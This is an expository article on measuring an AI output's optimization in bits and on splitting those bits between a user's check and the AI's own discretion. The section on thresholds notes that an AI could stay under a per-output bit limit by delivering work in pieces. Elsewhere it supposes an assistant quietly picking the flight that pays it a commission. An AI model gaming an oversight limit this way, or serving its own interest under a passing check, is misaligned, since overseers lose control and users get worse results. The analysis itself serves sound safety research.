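# Measuring the optimization in an AI's output as bits of search-space reduction

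## How optimization is counted in bits

Optimization power measures how improbably good a result is. It compares the result reached with all the possible results and expresses the comparison in bits, the unit information theory uses to count yes-or-no choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in 2008 in a series of blog posts. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies goals and planning in the abstract, still use it because it puts engineers, natural selection and AI systems on one scale. It also adds to the worry that if an AI has picked one design out of an astronomical number, a great deal of optimization went into that design, none of it done by the person who asked for it.

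### The count

The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs a space of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which is a ranking of those outcomes from worst to best (ties are fine). Take the outcome that came about. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The fraction is the size of the target, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimization power:

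optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), give a case small enough to do by hand. Someone gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4. It takes two halvings to get from the whole space down to a quarter of it, so the result is worth 2 bits. The whole scale for eight outcomes runs like this:

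| Outcome reached | At least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 of 8 | 3.00 |
| 2nd | 2 of 8 | 2.00 |
| 3rd | 3 of 8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 5 of 8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6 of 8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7 of 8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 of 8 | 0.00 |

With a million possible outcomes, the best one scores log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes that figure from the wiki of the forum LessWrong. The wiki describes such a solution as one that would take a million random tries to match. Armstrong asks what "a million random tries" means, which is a fair question because "random" is undefined until someone specifies how probable each outcome is.

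The base distribution is the probability of each outcome before anyone optimizes. Plain counting treats every outcome as equally likely. In general, the optimization power of a result is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, under the base distribution, of doing at least that well. The number of bits therefore depends on the base distribution. If the top two of the eight outcomes had a combined probability of 1/32 instead of 1/4, second place would be worth 5 bits instead of 2.

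The ranking of outcomes matters as much as their probabilities. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, yet we don't need an optimizer to explain the sequence that comes up. An improbable result counts as optimized only if it also ranks near the top of an ordering that somebody or something was plausibly pursuing.

A random draw from the eight outcomes in the table scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is very weak evidence of optimization. Random selection reaches 20 bits only about once in a million tries, so at that level luck is no longer a serious explanation. Yudkowsky also interprets the number this way, as a measure of how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which makes a high count strong evidence that there is one.

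A commenter on the post pointed out that a result can be unlikely to arise by luck and still be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer that might have been at work would have delivered at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result suggests there wasn't one, even though luck does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The bit count measures only the probability of doing this well by luck. Judging whether an optimizer was at work also requires an estimate of what one would probably have produced, which the formula doesn't include.

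The number of bits depends only on the result, not on the effort spent reaching it. An AI that finds a design in a second gets the same score for it as a committee that took ten years. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Optimization*, a reader objected that by this standard the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option. The post had already accounted for effort separately: it suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

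### Why a logarithm

Optimization is counted in bits mostly because the raw fractions are too small to work with easily. You would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, and most optimized things are at least that improbable. Taking the logarithm turns these tiny fractions into numbers that people can compare. It also turns multiplication into addition. If one choice hits a 1-in-8 target (3 bits) and an independent choice hits a 1-in-4 target (2 bits), together they hit a 1-in-32 target (5 bits).

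*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007), by Robert Hazen and colleagues, applies the same formula in biology and calls the quantity functional information. It replaces Yudkowsky's preference ordering with a degree of function, such as how tightly a molecule binds its target. Its simplest example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, about 141 trillion. Hazen and colleagues guess that around 1,000 of them would work, including FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN. That is one string in 141 billion, or 37 bits (the chapter gives 36). If only one string worked, the result would be 47 bits.

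The same example shows that a longer output need not carry more bits, because bits measure how much of the output had to be right. Any message that opens with the 22 letters FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST will bring the fire engines, whatever follows. Even with a thousand letters of gibberish added, the count cannot exceed about 103 bits, which is 22 letters at 4.7 bits each.

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, extend the formula beyond biology to languages, computer code and scientific knowledge. Its main practical weakness, which they acknowledge, is that calculating the number requires knowing how well every possible configuration of a system would have performed, and nobody can find that out for most complex systems. Yudkowsky concedes the same for most real-world problems and defends the measure as an ideal to approximate. A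 figure for a real car or program is therefore nearly always a rough estimate, and the exact figures come from toy cases like those in the table above.

### From outcomes to outputs

An AI system typically produces a text, a program, a design or a plan, and the outcome comes later, when someone uses it. To score the output itself, we have to measure the search over possible outputs instead of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) allows for both, describing a search through possible futures as planning and a search through possible designs as invention.

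A plan usually leads to a gamble over outcomes, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare plans. For example, it doesn't determine whether getting the fourth-best of eight outcomes for certain is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Comparing plans also requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the probability that each plan leads to each outcome. Yudkowsky uses these to rank all possible plans by expected utility, then calculates the share that do at least as well as the one chosen.

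MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe a way to avoid using utilities: score every outcome in bits and average over the outcomes that an action might bring. The coin toss then scores 1.5 bits, the average of 3 and 0, and the certain fourth place scores 1. But the worst outcome scores zero bits whether it is a mild disappointment or a catastrophe, so the coin toss scores higher either way. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers several attempts to bring utilities into the count, finds a fault in each, and leaves the problem unsolved.

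Yudkowsky's standard example of a designed object is a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would produce a vehicle of any kind. If only the parts of the air conditioner were shuffled, nearly every result would still be a car, but without working air conditioning. Few people value a Corolla for its own sake, but it can be ranked by what it lets the owner do, which is enough to count the designs that would serve at least as well. The Corolla is heavily optimized but a long way from optimal, since some of those designs are faster, safer and cheaper to run.

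To score another planner's plans, a judge has to work out what each plan would lead to. If the planner has better information than the judge, some of its best plans will look mediocre, and the judge will underestimate its optimization power. This problem matters more the cleverer the planner is. According to *Optimization*, the sign of it is that the planner's results keep beating the judge's expectations.

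The count so far applies to a single result. For a process that could produce many different outputs, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of bits by which one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If someone samples it twice and keeps the better answer, the chance of a good answer rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The divergence from the base distribution is ¾·log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼·log₂(¼ ÷ ½), or about 0.19 bits.

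This keep-the-best procedure is common in AI work, where it is called best-of-n, with n being the number of samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) uses a case with the same arithmetic to show how easily the count can be wrong. The standard formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 2 bits for ten samples. With two equally likely answers, the true figure is 0.99 bits, and it can't exceed 1 however many samples are drawn, because choosing between two equally likely answers is worth at most one bit. The formula's value, however, keeps increasing with n.

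### Checks and delegated selection

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book one of the 1,024 tickets on sale for a flight to Lisbon. The traveller wants to pay less than €200 and land before noon, and reads the confirmation to see whether the booking meets both conditions. This is a check, meaning a test by a person or a program that accepts or rejects an output after it is produced. If 16 of the tickets would pass, those 16 are the accepted set, including any that the assistant would never have picked.

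The assistant looked through the 1,024 tickets in the traveller's place and came back with one. This narrowing is delegated selection, and going from 1,024 tickets to 1 takes 10 bits of it. The assistant may not have ranked the tickets as the traveller would. It might have favoured the one with the most legroom, or the one that paid it the largest commission, and the price and arrival time on the confirmation would look fine in either case.

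Economists have studied arrangements like this for decades. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) uses the example of companies that want to merge. The companies search through possible ways to structure the deal and propose one, which a regulator accepts or rejects. In the paper's main model, the companies examine n candidates, each with one value for the regulator and another for themselves, and present only one. The regulator never sees the others and can influence the choice only by announcing in advance which proposals it will accept.

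If the regulator sets the right minimum for how much a proposal must be worth to it, it can expect at least half the value it would have got by searching n candidates itself, however badly the companies' interests conflict with its own. It does not need to know what the companies stand to gain, but it does need to know how many candidates they looked at and, more importantly, to be able to tell what a proposal is worth to it. The regulator would misjudge a proposal with a defect it cannot see, and people fear such hidden defects in the work of a capable AI.

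In mathematics, an answer can be far harder to find than to check. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map from a complex space to itself can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. A counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable, appeared in July 2026. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why it looked like a miracle. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish (the post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip), while a generic degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute force would almost certainly never have found the counterexample. Checking it takes one short calculation, which gives −2, and confirmation that the map sends three different points to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal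 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, ran the check in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

Producing that map took a great deal of selection by any reasonable count, and the AI did much of it. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* linked the measure to danger from the beginning, arguing that an AI must be a powerful optimization process to harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Yet it is hard to see why anyone should fear three polynomials. When an output has already passed a check, whether many bits of delegated selection signal danger depends on how many of those bits the check required of any output and how many it left to the AI.

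## What the number depends on

We need a total before we can divide an output's bits between the check and the AI, and the output alone does not determine that total. "This output embodies 60 bits" means nothing until we specify the base distribution, the ordering, and the thing to score, which can be an outcome, a plan or a policy (a rule for acting in many situations). One small program is enough to show how much the total changes when any of these changes.

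### One sorting program, several totals

The program sorts three numbers into ascending order. Software runs routines like it billions of times a day while sorting longer lists, so saving even one instruction is worthwhile. In 2023, AlphaDev, an AI system from Google DeepMind, produced new routines of this kind. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, then searched for them by more conventional means and published this one, which has 11 machine instructions, the fewest possible in their setting. Each instruction copies one storage slot to another, compares two slots, or copies only if the last comparison had a particular result. The program contains no constants, so running it on the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3 proves that it works.

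The first base distribution is random typing, where each character is drawn from the 128 in the ASCII set and is worth 7 bits. The program is 154 characters long, counting spaces and line breaks, so the count would be 1,078 bits if only this exact text would do. But 11 of the spaces are optional, and leaving them out makes room for a comment that can contain anything. Thousands of other programs would sort just as well. The count is therefore at most about 1,000 bits.

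The base distribution could instead consist of programs that run. There are four kinds of instruction, each acting on two of four slots, which makes 64 possible instructions and 64¹¹ = 2⁶⁶ programs of this length. Nearly all of them just scramble the numbers. Ullrich and Hack counted 33,612 solutions, or 5,602 after using symmetries and keeping only programs that leave the numbers in ascending order. The first count gives 51 bits and the second gives 53.5. Both figures are about 950 bits lower than before because the new base distribution already contains the rules for writing an instruction.

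In this tiny language every program is valid, but in most languages a compiler rejects some programs. For *Compilation Quotient (CQ)*, Szabó, Winterer and Su (2024) generated over 12 million short programs that obeyed the grammar of one of 12 languages and tried to compile them. In C, 48% compiled, so requiring a program to compile accounts for about 1 bit. In C++ the share was 0.6% (7.4 bits) and in Rust 0.0004% (18 bits). Changing the base distribution from grammatical programs to compiling ones therefore lowers the measured optimization of a sorting routine by 18 bits in Rust but only about 1 bit in C.

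Even "programs that compile" can describe more than one base distribution. A reader of the blog post *How Many C Programs Are There?* pointed out that a valid C program can consist almost entirely of garbage inside quotation marks. A uniform draw from long C programs would almost always return such filler rather than anything a person might write. Szabó and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only one text string, and their percentages apply to that restricted grammar and to programs under 256 bytes.

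The last base distribution is what a competent programmer would write. Nobody has measured it for this task, so the figures are guesses for illustration. If nine programmers in ten would produce a working routine, then a working routine is worth 0.15 bits. The textbook method takes 12 instructions. If one programmer in a thousand would find an 11-instruction version, that version is worth 10 bits.

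| Base distribution | What counts as at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 154 random characters | Sorts correctly | At most about 1,000 |
| 11 random instructions | Sorts correctly | 51 to 54 |
| 11 random instructions | Sorts correctly, and no other program is faster | Up to 66 |
| Competent programmers (assumed) | Sorts correctly | 0.15 |
| Competent programmers (assumed) | Sorts correctly in 11 instructions | 10 |

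The second and third rows differ only in the ordering of programs. Ullrich and Hack could list every solution and time them all, and if exactly one program is fastest, it scores the full 66 bits. For a customer who wanted the numbers in descending order, the same program fails, and it scores zero if all failures rank equally.

The space of possible programs is also a choice, and the best program in one space may not be the best in a larger one. The AlphaDev team's programs also load the numbers from memory and store them back. To support their claim that no program shorter than their 17 instructions existed, the team had to consider roughly 10³² programs (about 2¹⁰⁶). Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, and noted that an obvious way to save instructions is to write a loop instead of repeating code.

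Yudkowsky anticipated the competent-programmer problem in *Measuring Optimization Power*. People discount a solution that looks obvious to them, even one that a chimpanzee would find very hard, because they reach it without noticeable effort. They measure how improbable it is that someone with a basic level of intelligence would do as well. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress, since the machines of 2008 did worse than the obvious solutions and so scored nothing or seemed actively stupid. By the same reasoning, the 11-instruction routine would be obvious to a mind much better at programming than any human, and its count would be close to zero.

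### Outcomes, plans and policies

Each time the sorting program runs on three numbers in random order, it selects the one sorted arrangement out of six, which counts as 2.6 bits. Over a million independent runs, the outcomes add up to 2.6 million bits, but the program still scores only 51 to 54 bits when compared with random instructions. Both figures are correct because they measure different things, the outcomes and the program that produced them.

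The number of bits depends on whether one counts each solution separately. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers optimized once, in building it, whereas the machine had to optimize every game separately. A person who sees how to write a program that solves many problems will rate all the solutions together as no more impressive than writing the program. A commenter was uneasy about counting each solution, because a machine that solves Rubik's cubes would then become more powerful every time someone handed it a cube. The commenter proposed measuring the machine's power by the expected number of bits for a single attempt and treating the running total as a separate quantity.

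Scoring outcomes also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* use the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits. If the owner puts that chance at one in a million, the same result counts as about 20 bits.

A critic replied that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings, and that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem". For the robot, a fairly good way to find the default is to set up the same messy room without the robot and see what happens. Finding a default is harder when the optimizer is part of how we understand the situation. If a friend is driving you to the airport, you expect to arrive whichever way the car turns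 at the next junction. To get a default, you have to forget that the driver is heading for the airport while keeping everything else you know, and there is no general method for doing that.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that measuring an agent that acts over time also requires choosing when to measure the state of the world and which reference agent to compare with, and finds no natural way to make either choice. Recent theoretical papers tend to write their choices into the definitions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines optimizing power relative to an initial distribution over states of the world and a target function. At zero power the distribution is unchanged, and as power grows, probability concentrates where the target function is high. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead starts from a uniform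 distribution over policies and treats optimization pressure as whatever allows an agent to depart from it. A figure from one framework can't be used in the other.

### Improbable results and the effort behind them

The number of bits doesn't measure effort, which depends on how many steps the particular searcher took and the resources each step used. A high number is easily mistaken for a sign of hard work, and one commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to having thought sloppily about power versus effort for years.

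Another commenter used two tasks to show that a higher bit count doesn't always mean a harder task. The first is to output ten million bits in which no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can produce such a string. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song in MP3 format. This seems much harder, but the bit count is lower because vastly more strings qualify.

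Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the pattern at once. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher that could only submit whole strings and be told "yes" or "no". This answer supports the arithmetic, but it also implies that the count is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a searcher that can see patterns.

To find a program that sorts three numbers, Ullrich and Hack's search examined about 7,000 partial programs, while AlphaDev examined 400,000. In its best configuration, Ullrich and Hack's search took 97 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, while AlphaDev's main method took six minutes on specialised chips. Random guessing would have needed over a thousand trillion tries on average.

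Evaluators of AI systems often want to know about effort. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a measure of the least spending a model needs to reach a fixed target score. This measure also depends on the choice of target, and it has no finite value for a model that can't reach the target. Its advantage is that evaluators can observe spending.

### Six requirements and what they force

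MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped that optimization might turn out like information, which was a vague idea until Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had left them without a satisfactory way to use utilities. In August 2023 they wrote down formally what they wanted from a measure that compares the default distribution over outcomes with the distribution an action leads to:

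- It changes continuously as the probabilities and utilities change.
- It stays the same if someone multiplies every utility by the same positive number.
- It stays the same if someone adds the same number to every utility.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- For a random mixture of two actions, it is the corresponding average of their scores. (This is convex-linearity.)

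They also had an informal seventh requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. Most importantly, it should offer something beyond expected utility.

Together the first six rule out nearly everything interesting. By the last of them, an action's score must be an average of scores for single outcomes. By the fifth, those outcome scores must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two scales that agree on every gamble can differ only in their unit and their zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The fourth requirement puts the zero at the default's expected utility. Every measure that meets all six therefore has this form:

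optimization = c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default)

Here c is a positive number that sets the unit, such as 1 divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called the result moderately strong evidence, because c might depend on the default and the utilities in some subtle way that still makes the measure interesting, though nobody has an example of such a c.

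Yudkowsky's measure avoids this by failing three of the six. It is not continuous. If the third best of eight outcomes improves until it ties with the second, the score for second place drops from 2 bits to 1.42. The measure can also be above zero when expected utility has not changed, and it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

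Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. He uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The optimization in an action is the smallest divergence from the default that would achieve at least as much expected utility. Suppose a robot tidies a room and demolishes the house next door, and its owner's utility ignores the neighbours. The demolition adds nothing to the robot's score, because a smaller change would have achieved the same utility. A separate formula covers actions that make things worse.

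This measure meets the other five requirements, but it applies to whole distributions and is no longer an average over single outcomes, so "this output embodies N bits" loses its usual meaning. KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. In the order the proposal uses, a guaranteed best outcome scores infinitely many bits if the default distribution allowed any worse outcome. In the opposite order, a guarantee of a correct sorting program scores 51 to 54 bits against random instructions, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure.

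MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel doubted the whole project and had no plans to continue it. They thought utility functions might already be the right concept, since these directly measure how well things are going, or that the right concept might not involve utilities at all, as Alex Altair, another optimization researcher, believes. They also worried that copying information theory put form over substance, and that a good measure would have to come from a clear use.

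One reader questioned the requirements themselves, using the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth requirement gives it the higher score, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. That is reasonable for a measure of success, but awkward for anyone who wants to use the number to detect danger.

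### Does dependence on a frame matter?

The ordering is the hardest choice to make for an AI, since it is supposed to reflect what the system is pursuing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that for nearly all systems, whether they meaningfully have a goal depends on an arbitrary reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) notes that information is relative to a prior and energy to a reference frame, and both are still used successfully in physics and engineering, so a theory only has to state its frame.

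The second position seems right about measurement in general. Heights are useful because everyone knows they are measured from sea level, but bits of optimization have no agreed baseline yet. A 2026 experiment shows how much this matters in practice.

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured AI systems by how many bits someone would have to add for the system to reproduce a target. Fewer bits mean a stronger system. In 100 chess games, specifying a move took an average of 9.8 bits when a language model treated the game as ordinary text, and 6.5 bits once a chess program had ruled out the illegal moves. For short stories, the number of bits rose with each stricter standard for an acceptable retelling, and fell from 292 to 128 per story when the system could try 64 summaries instead of one.

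The largest effect came from an experiment on proteins, where the task was to generate a sequence that passed tests for belonging to the right family. Telling the system which required feature a failed candidate lacked cut the average from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all of that drop came from the failure rate, which fell from 32% to 2%. A success adds only a few bits to the total, while a failure adds over 1,000, because the system then has to spell out the original sequence in full. With a smaller penalty for failure, the improvement would have been much smaller. The experiments were small, and Qin and Zhang warn against extrapolating from them. They conclude that any such figure depends on the task distribution, the standard of acceptance, the model, its tools and its computing budget.

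### Thresholds

Suppose a laboratory adopted the rule that any output with more than 100 bits of optimization is dangerous. The sorting program would be over the limit when measured against random characters, but well under it when measured against random instructions. Unless the rule specifies a base distribution, an ordering and what to score, two careful people can apply it to the same output and reach opposite conclusions.

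The rule can be applied once all three are specified, but that doesn't make it sensible. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then encloses the Sun in solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. When outcomes are ranked by the AI's own goal, this one scores at most one bit. The three-number sorting program, which could hardly hurt anyone, scores at least fifty bits against random instructions.

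The number also depends on how much work is counted together. The bits of independent choices add up, so enough harmless work will exceed any limit. A few dozen sorted lists, for example, would exceed 100 bits. An AI could also stay under a limit by delivering its work in pieces. One instruction of the sorting program is worth at most 6 bits, so a limit of 10 bits per output would never stop an AI that supplied one instruction at a time.

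The rule would probably be easiest to defend if it counted bits relative to what competent people already produce. Familiar kinds of output have a track record, and a high count would at least identify the unfamiliar ones. But the count changes with what people know. The 11-instruction program is now in print, so any programmer can copy it. As they do, its 10 bits shrink towards zero, although the program works exactly as before.

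## Dividing the bits between the check and the AI's choice

A limit on total bits counts all bits equally, but the bits in a checked output come from two sources, the check and the AI's choice. In the flight example, narrowing the 1,024 tickets to the 16 that met the traveller's conditions takes 6 bits, which every assistant must supply to pass the check. Narrowing the 16 to one takes another 4 bits, and the assistant is free to choose any of the 16. These add up to the 10 bits of delegated selection. The division is exact for any check and any base distribution.

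### The decomposition

Let p be the base distribution and S the set of outputs the check accepts, including any it accepts by mistake. A random draw from p passes with probability p(S), so passing the check requires −log₂ p(S) bits. Let q be the distribution of the AI's outputs, all of which we assume pass.

One more distribution is needed, "p given S". To get it, delete every output that fails the check and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. Then, with D standing for KL divergence:

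D(q‖p) = −log₂ p(S) + D(q‖p given S)

The left side is the total number of bits. The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to pass the check, and the second is the number added by the AI's choice among the outputs that pass.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this in a few lines as part of a lemma about training. To draw an accepted output y from the base distribution, you have to draw something that passes, and that something has to be y. So p(y) = p(S) × p(y given S), and therefore:

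log₂(q(y) ÷ p(y)) = log₂(q(y) ÷ p(y given S)) − log₂ p(S)

Averaging both sides over the AI's outputs turns the left side into D(q‖p) and the first term on the right into D(q‖p given S). The last term is the same for every y, so averaging does not change it.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An AI that always passes the check must therefore depart from the base distribution by at least the number of bits demanded. It departs by exactly that much only if it draws from p given S. The simplest way to do so is rejection sampling, which means drawing from the base distribution until an output passes and returning that output.

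Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible outputs, about a million, all equally likely, and 2⁸ = 256 of them pass. The check demands 12 bits whatever the AI does, and the rest depends on its habits:

| What the AI does | Bits demanded | Discretion used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws evenly from all 256 accepted outputs | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Draws evenly from 16 favourites | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Always gives the same accepted output | 12 | 8 | 20 |

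The second term can't exceed 8 bits here because all the outputs are equally likely. Suppose instead that the base distribution gives one of the 256 accepted outputs only a millionth of their combined probability. An AI that always chose that output would score about 20 bits on the second term, even with only 256 outputs to choose from. The second term can exceed the logarithm of the number of accepted outputs because it measures how far the AI's choices depart from the base distribution, while the logarithm limits how much freedom the AI has.

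Tightening a check moves bits from the AI's choice to the check. In the sorting example, 5,602 of the 2⁶⁶ programs with 11 instructions leave the numbers in ascending order. If an AI always supplies the same one of these, the check accounts for 53.5 of its 66 bits and the AI's choice accounts for the other 12.5. If the customer also requires the fastest program, and only one is fastest, the check accounts for all 66. An AI that was already supplying that program wouldn't have to change its output.

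The number of bits a check requires is easy to estimate when it is small. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses p given S as the ideal when training a language model, and notes that p(S) is the rate at which the base model's own answers pass. If one answer in 4,096 passes, the check requires 12 bits. At 50 bits, a million samples would almost certainly contain no passes, so the estimate has to come from mathematics instead.

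### A prime factor and a plan

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Suppose a user gives an AI a 2,048-bit number, the product of two 1,024-bit primes, and asks for one of the primes. The user can check the answer with a single division.

About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves roughly 2^1013.5 candidates, so picking a particular one takes about 1,013.5 bits. Two candidates pass the check, so the check accounts for about 1,012.5 bits. The remaining bit is the AI's choice of which factor to give. If the user wants both factors, that bit is the order in which the AI lists them. If the user also asks for the smaller one first, in a fixed format, the AI has no choice left.

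If the base distribution is instead all 1,024-bit numbers, prime or not, the bits demanded rise by 9.5 and the discretion stays at 1 bit. The check and the format determine the number of accepted answers, so this limit on discretion avoids much of the trouble that base distributions cause for the total.

Suppose an AI writes a 2,000-word plan for moving a hospital to a new building, and an examiner grades it with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it includes a budget. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the AI has two equally likely options at each word, which gives 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible plans, and that half of them satisfy each question, independently of the other questions. Satisfying all ten questions then accounts for 10 bits, and the AI's choice among the plans that pass accounts for the other 1,990. If only one plan in a billion passed, the split would be about 30 bits and 1,970.

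Both outputs reflect more than a thousand bits of selection, and a limit on the total would separate them only if it fell between 1,014 and 2,000 bits. They differ in how much of the selection the user controls. The length of the check doesn't indicate how much the user controls, because "divides this number exactly" is shorter than a rubric but requires a hundred times as many bits.

The two cases also differ in how easily the user could do without the AI's choice. If the check demands *b* bits, rejection sampling takes 2^*b* tries on average. For the hospital plan that is 1,024 tries, so anyone who can sample from the base distribution, perhaps by using an older and weaker model, can get a passing plan without relying on the AI's choice. The plan might be poor, because only the rubric selects it. The prime factor would take 2^1012.5 tries, but there the AI's choice amounts to only one bit.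 The difficult outputs are those, such as a working design for a complicated machine, where the check demands too many bits for rejection sampling to be practical and still leaves many bits to the AI.

### Accepted outputs that do the same thing

Most of the 1,990 bits in the hospital plan probably make no practical difference. For example, "Move the patients on Sunday" and "on Sunday, move the patients" lead to the same move. Two accepted outputs are behaviourally equivalent if using either one has the same effects, and counting groups of equivalent outputs gives a more useful figure than counting texts. If the plan contains 40 real decisions with two acceptable options each, and everything else is wording, the AI has 40 bits of discretion that matter.

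The 5,602 sorting programs all return the same sorted numbers, so if only the answer matters, they form a single group and the 12.5 bits of discretion fall to zero. But some run faster than others, so for a user who cares about speed they form separate groups. Someone has to decide which differences count. Ignoring too many will give a measurement of zero discretion even when the AI is making real choices, while counting trivial differences such as punctuation will add thousands of bits that obscure those choices.

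d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, had to settle this for ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct answers. For each problem, a program both checks the answer and identifies which of the correct answers it is. One group of problems asks the AI to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A triangle coloured with three colours has six valid colourings, worth 2.6 bits, but all six are the same pattern with the colours swapped. If swapping colours makes no difference, the triangle leaves no discretion at all.

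One result changed a lot when the researchers repeated some analyses with broader definitions of "the same answer". They had invented a training method that gave models more varied answers, and on the hardest Python problems in that analysis it added 0.42 distinct correct answers in eight tries. Some of those answers were divisors of a number n, and when a divisor d and its partner n/d counted as one answer, the advantage fell to zero. With more neutral wording in the prompt, an advantage of 0.50 survived the same change of definition.

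### How AI systems use the room they have

ModeBench shows that current models mostly don't spread their answers around, even when they have a lot of discretion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 32 Python problems at the third of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, 512 times each. On average, a problem had about 355 different correct answers, and the model found 1.34 of them. If 355 answers are equally likely, the model's choice among them can account for at most 8.5 bits, and a model that nearly always gives the same one or two uses roughly 8.

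Six other models gave similar results on ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues calculated an effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally common answers that would produce as many repeats as they saw. It ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of this repetition comes from the prompts. More neutral wording in some algebra problems raised the number of distinct solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by about 0.9.

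Ordinary training is enough to explain eight bits of discretion, without any purposeful choice. Developers often train models by rewarding every correct answer equally. A correct answer that starts out slightly more likely than the others comes up more often, so it earns more reward and becomes more likely still. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before such training and as few as 22 afterwards. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same tendency mathematically. In its analysis, training raises a correct answer's probability in proportion to the probability it already had.

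The figure of 8 bits also depends on the comparison with an even draw. Suppose that before training, 60% of a model's correct answers to some problem were the same familiar one, and hundreds of others shared the remaining 40%. If the trained model always gives the familiar answer, it uses only log₂(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.74 bits, of discretion relative to the untrained model. So the second term also depends on the base distribution, even though the count of accepted answers doesn't. The untrained model is probably the better comparison for measuring what training changed, while an even draw is better for measuring how predictable the answers are.

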